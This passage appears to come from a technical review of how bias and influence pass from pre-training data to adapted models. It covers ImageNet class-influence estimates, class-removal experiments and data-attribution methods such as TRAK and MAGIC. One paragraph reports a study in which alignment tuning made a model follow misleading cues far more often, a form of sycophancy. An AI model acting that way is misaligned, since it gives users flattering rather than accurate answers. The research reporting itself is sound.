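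The obvious edits to the fine-tuning data failed to remove the bias. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. In the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues removed every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. The pre-trained model's pattern of bias across those terms had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with 0.09 for a model without pre-training. This is the part of the study closest to the lab's work with people-free photographs, and both suggest that when the target data has no information about a feature, the fine-tuned model's treatment of that feature comes from the source model.

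Altering the source model may help more when its features stay frozen. *BiasFlow* (2026) tests this with a CelebA model trained to predict hair colour, a task in which gender is the shortcut. The model is then given a new last layer to detect smiles. Reducing its reliance on gender before the transfer cut the disparity between groups from 9.5% to 5.5%. The paper describes its transfer results as mixed and does not claim to identify the cause of the gains.

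Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) present *Bias after Prompting* as a correction to the view that bias does not transfer in language models. They studied models that users adapt by writing prompts rather than by training. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's choice. For each of the four models they tested, the correlation between bias with and without a task prompt was at least 0.94.

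Since prompting leaves every weight unchanged, a high correlation is not surprising. The correlation is also measured across 40 occupations within each model, so it shows that the same occupations stay stereotyped, even if the bias shrinks. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, average bias fell from 22% to 10% under prompting while the correlation stayed high. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is closer to the lab's question because it does change the weights. The correlations there were 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, and the amount of bias fell only modestly. They make no causal claim, and the tuning data may contain the same stereotypes as the pre-training data.

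Work from 2026 suggests that the answer depends on the bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before and after fine-tuning. The biases that best survived rewording of the question were also the most likely to match the original model's preferred answer, which suggests that the fine-tuned model inherited them. But fine-tuning also doubled the share of biased answers, from 17.8% to 35.8%. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds a bias that comes almost entirely from fine-tuning. One model changed its answer to follow a misleading cue in 5.3% of cases it could otherwise answer correctly before fine-tuning, and in 57.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning.

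## Tracing predictions back to ImageNet classes and images

The tests so far all began with a suspect feature, but Jain and colleagues didn't need one to estimate the transfer influence of every ImageNet class.

One obvious way to test whether an ImageNet class matters is to remove it, pre-train a new model, adapt the model to the target task and see what changes. Jain and colleagues expected this leave-one-out method to reveal little because ImageNet's classes are redundant. It has more than 100 dog breeds, so a model that never sees a beagle can still learn about fur and snouts from the others, and its accuracy on pet photographs would hardly change. Testing each breed this way would suggest that no dog class matters, even if removing all of them would greatly reduce accuracy.

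### Averaging over random halves of ImageNet

They therefore removed many classes at once. They drew 7,540 random subsets of 500 classes, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and adapted every one of these source models to the target task. The transfer influence of a source class $C$ on a target image $t$ is

$$\text{Infl}[C \to t] = \mathbb{E}_S\left[f(t;S) \mid C \subset S\right] - \mathbb{E}_S\left[f(t;S) \mid C \not\subset S\right].$$

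Here $S$ is the random subset, and $f(t;S)$ is the probability the adapted model gives to the correct label of $t$. The first term averages $f(t;S)$ over models whose source data included the class, and the second averages it over models whose source data did not.

Suppose the source dataset has four classes, each subset contains two of them, and the target image is a bird from CIFAR-10.

| Source classes in the subset | Probability given to "bird" |
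|---|---|
| Ostrich, sorrel horse | 0.80 |
| Ostrich, fire engine | 0.90 |
| Bookshop, sorrel horse | 0.40 |
| Bookshop, fire engine | 0.60 |

The average is 0.85 with ostriches and 0.50 without them, so "ostrich" has an influence of +0.35. For "sorrel horse" the averages are 0.60 and 0.75, which gives −0.15. "Bookshop" has an influence of −0.35, but we can't conclude from these four models that bookshops are harmful, because every subset without bookshops contains ostriches. Over thousands of random subsets, such coincidences mostly average out. Each ImageNet class is present in about 3,770 of the 7,540 subsets and missing from the rest, so every model contributes to the estimates for all 1,000 classes.

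The four influences in the example (0.35, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.35) add up to zero, as do the real ones, apart from sampling noise. Every subset has the same number of classes, so leaving one out means including another. Transfer influence therefore compares a class with its average replacement. Jain and colleagues interpret a negative value to mean that the class hurts the prediction, but a harmless class that helps less than most would also score below zero. Testing whether a class does harm requires removing it from the full dataset without replacing it.

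### Removing the lowest-ranked classes

Jain and colleagues ran that removal test on all eleven target datasets. They ranked the ImageNet classes by their average influence over the target images. For CIFAR-10, "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse" were near the top, which makes sense because CIFAR-10 includes frogs and horses. "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were near the bottom. They then removed classes from the bottom of the ranking, pre-trained new models on the rest of ImageNet, and adapted them with frozen features.

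As a baseline, they also pre-trained models only on ImageNet classes related to the target categories. They chose the classes directly above or below each target category in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs for the first two columns.

| Target dataset | Full ImageNet | Lowest-ranked classes removed | Related classes only |
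|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 36.08 ± 1.07 | 36.88 ± 0.74 | – |
| Birdsnap | 38.42 ± 0.40 | 39.19 ± 0.38 | 26.74 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.69 ± 0.79 | 87.03 ± 0.30 | 82.28 |
| Caltech-256 | 74.97 ± 0.27 | 75.24 ± 0.21 | 67.42 |
| Cars | 39.55 ± 0.32 | 40.59 ± 0.57 | 21.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16 ± 0.30 | 83.64 ± 0.40 | 75.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37 ± 0.58 | 61.46 ± 0.59 | 55.21 |
| Flowers | 82.92 ± 0.52 | 82.89 ± 0.48 | – |
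| Food | 56.19 ± 0.14 | 56.85 ± 0.27 | 39.36 |
| Pets | 83.41 ± 0.55 | 87.59 ± 0.24 | 87.16 |
| SUN397 | 50.15 ± 0.23 | 51.34 ± 0.29 | – |

Accuracy rose by more than four points on Pets and about two and a half on CIFAR-10, but didn't improve on Flowers. Removing the highest-ranked classes lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones, so the ranking does reflect how classes affect accuracy.

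Pre-training on only related classes worked much worse than pre-training on all of ImageNet, except on Pets. Part of the reason is probably the amount of data. ImageNet has many dog breeds, which are relevant to Pets, but far fewer kinds of car, and a model trained on only a handful of classes may not learn good general features. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the source classes' relevance from the effect of their number.

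Some of the smaller gains are doubtful. On Aircraft and Caltech-101, the improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the full-ImageNet results, and on Caltech-256 the two are equal. This comparison is a little strict, since an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. But the middle column reports each dataset's best accuracy across different numbers of removed classes. Picking the best of several noisy averages inflates the figure, and the full-ImageNet column involves no such selection.

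Jain and colleagues probably also used the same test images to rank the classes and to score the result. They list a training set and a test set for each target dataset, but no separate set for the ranking. Their code instructions, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms (2024), show that the function that computes influences takes the number of validation labels as an input, so the ranking seems to come from evaluation images rather than training images. This reuse is unlikely to explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the ranking averages over thousands of images and the removal test uses new models. It could more easily explain gains of half a point. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), a later paper from the lab on choosing text for language models, avoided the problem by using separate examples from each task for selecting data and for testing.

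### Ostriches, horses and a flying lawnmower

Besides guiding the removal of classes, influences on individual images can help find images that the dataset's labels don't single out. CIFAR-10 labels every bird "bird", so its labels can't be used to find only the ostriches. ImageNet has an ostrich class, and sorting CIFAR-10 images by the influence of that class brings ostrich-like birds to the top. The same method works for classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The images that "starfish" influences most have a similar shape, and those that "rapeseed" influences most are yellow-green. Jain and colleagues show the top-ranked images but don't report what share of them are correct.

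Influences can also suggest why an adapted model makes a mistake. One CIFAR-10 photograph shows a dog that the model often labels a horse. The ImageNet class with the most negative influence on this image is "sorrel horse". When Jain and colleagues removed that class and repeated the whole process 20 times, the models recognised the dog more often.

This explanation works less reliably than the example suggests. In a broader check, they removed each of 14 classes in turn and examined 26 class-image pairs in which the class had a strongly negative influence on the image. After removal, the models classified the image correctly more often in 16 pairs (61.5%), less often in 9 (34.6%), and equally often in one. If removal made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. In a larger set of 112 images, accuracy rose on 53% and fell on 34%.

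The success rate is modest, given that these were the images for which the method predicted the most harm. Jain and colleagues point out that removing a class also removes training images, and that this loss can outweigh the benefit. The use of random halves may also contribute, because an influence measured by swapping one class for another need not match the effect of deleting that class from all of ImageNet.

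A third use is to find individual source images that cause problems. The source images with the most positive influence on a CIFAR-10 test image were often cases of data leakage, an overlap between the source training set and the target test set that can make the adapted model look better than it is. Those with the most negative influence were typically mislabelled, ambiguous or odd. One shows a lawnmower flying through the air, and its presence in ImageNet makes the adapted model worse at recognising a CIFAR-10 aeroplane of similar shape.

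### Why single images need ten times as many models

To measure the effects of single images, Jain and colleagues trained 71,828 models on random subsets of ImageNet's images. They don't report how much compute they used, but if each model took half an hour, like those for the class experiment, pre-training alone would take eight V100s about 187 days.

One image among 1.3 million has a tiny effect on a model, and variation from the other images easily hides it in a simple difference between averages. A datamodel estimates this effect better because it fits a weight for every source image at once, which accounts for the other images in each training subset. It is a linear model that predicts the adapted model's output on a target image from a list of zeros and ones recording which source images were in the subset.

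There are still far fewer trained models than weights to estimate, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly. Jain and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(t;S_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$ is the list of zeros and ones for the $i$-th of $m$ subsets. The last term is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it drives most weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable if only a few source images matter much to each prediction. Datamodels had no such advantage for whole classes, and simple differences did slightly better in the removal test on CIFAR-10.

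### How reliable the estimates are

Jain and colleagues checked in three ways whether 7,540 models were enough to estimate class influences. First, they repeatedly resampled their models with replacement and recomputed the influences. The spread of the results roughly levelled off by about 7,000 models. This is only weak evidence that they had enough models, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so the curve always looks flat eventually. Going from 6,000 to 7,540 models would reduce the spread by only about 11%.

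The other two checks were still improving at 6,000 models. The first tested how well the influences predicted the accuracy of models not used to estimate them. The second added 1,000 fake classes, assigned to the models at random, and counted how many reached the top 100. More models would therefore give better rankings, and perhaps larger gains from removing classes.

The influences carry over better to new networks than to new tasks. Jain and colleagues used the ResNet-18 ranking to choose source classes for a larger network, ResNet-50, and it worked fairly well. On other target datasets, the CIFAR-10 ranking was better than a random one, but removing its lowest-ranked classes didn't bring the same gains as removing the classes ranked lowest for the target dataset itself.

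A more serious limit is that the main results all use frozen features. Jain and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for results with full-network transfer, but that appendix doesn't seem to contain any. Judging by the group's 2020 results, unfreezing the network would raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than removing source classes would.

### Cheaper ways to prune the source data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity Drives Productivity*, replaced the thousands of models with one. Their label-mapping method runs an ordinary ImageNet model on the target images, counts how often it predicts each source class, and removes the classes with low counts. It could remove 40% to 80% of ImageNet's classes, depending on the target dataset, without lowering a ResNet-101's accuracy after transfer.

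Accuracy tended to rise at first as they removed classes, and then fall. This independently supports the claim that some source classes do harm, and their tests included full-network transfer. A vision transformer, a different type of network, did worse, losing accuracy on all three datasets they tried once they had removed 40% of the classes.

Choosing which 60% of the classes to remove and pre-training the ResNet-101 on the rest took 2.4 hours, compared with 5.4 hours for pre-training on all of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues say the Madry group's method takes more than 500 hours. They count all of that time against a single target task, although the same source models can be reused for many, and they wrongly describe the method as leave-one-out. They couldn't compare the accuracy of the two methods because the Madry group hadn't released its pruning results and reproducing them would have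 taken too much computation.

Label mapping also measures only whether a source class resembles the target images, not whether it helps models classify them. "Sorrel horse" would probably get a high count on CIFAR-10 because the dataset contains many horses, but the count would not show that the class leads models to misclassify a particular dog.

The benefit of choosing source data carefully may also depend on the amount of target data. *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that the choice of source dataset matters most when there are few target examples, and less as the number grows.

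### Data attribution after 2022

Members of the lab also worked on reducing the computation that attribution requires. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) matched the accuracy of datamodels on two standard tasks with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Their method needs only a handful of trained models and treats each one as approximately linear in its weights. It describes each example by its gradient, which measures how the output on that example would respond to a small change in each weight, and compresses the gradients with a random projection. It then applies a known formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.

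Park and colleagues also proposed the test that later papers use, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and calculate the rank correlation between the models' actual outputs and the outputs the attribution method predicted. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

*DsDm* used TRAK to select pre-training text from about 217 million passages of web data. Language models trained on the selected text did as well as models trained on random text with twice the computing power. Two standard methods that choose text for its resemblance to the target task often did no better than random selection, and some of the most useful passages looked like nonsense. These findings fit the poor results from WordNet's related classes, though in *DsDm* every method used the same amount of training data.

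In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how small the models used for attribution can be. On ImageNet, using scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target network lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. This supports using ResNet-18 influences for larger networks, although the full-sized network's score of 0.21 shows that attribution on ImageNet was still imprecise. Very small models were less dependable for language. Those trained with 370 times less computing power than the reference model predicted its performance poorly on two of six test sets.

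Accuracy improved sharply with Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the training loss and work backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final loss $f$ on a test example depends on that weight. The predicted effect of removing a set $R$ of examples is

$$f(\text{without } R) - f(\text{with all data}) \approx -\sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

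With a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images removed, MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Part of this improvement comes from the fact that MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it predicts how one specific model would have turned out, whereas a datamodel predicts an average over possible training runs.

The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the derivatives describe small changes to the full dataset. This could bring back the problem with dog breeds. A derivative measures the effect of one breed while all the others are present, so adding up the effects of 100 breeds may badly underestimate the effect of removing them all. Ilyas and Engstrom also do not test attribution across a transfer. In their experiments on pre-trained language models, they score only the fine-tuning data.

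MAGIC doesn't need a collection of retrained models, but each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, or 2,500 hours for all 10,000 test images. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by measuring well-chosen combinations of test examples and estimating the individual scores from them. On CIFAR-10 and a small language model, its two methods beat the available alternatives for the same number of backward passes.

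Long training runs are still a problem for MAGIC. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth produced usable scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in their larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

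Lee and colleagues also compared scores across training runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimiser. The rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs, with correlations of 0.09 at most, but patterns across whole families of data, such as worked examples or basic sums, recurred. Someone choosing source data for a model that hasn't been trained yet should therefore trust class scores averaged over many models more than one model's scores for single images.
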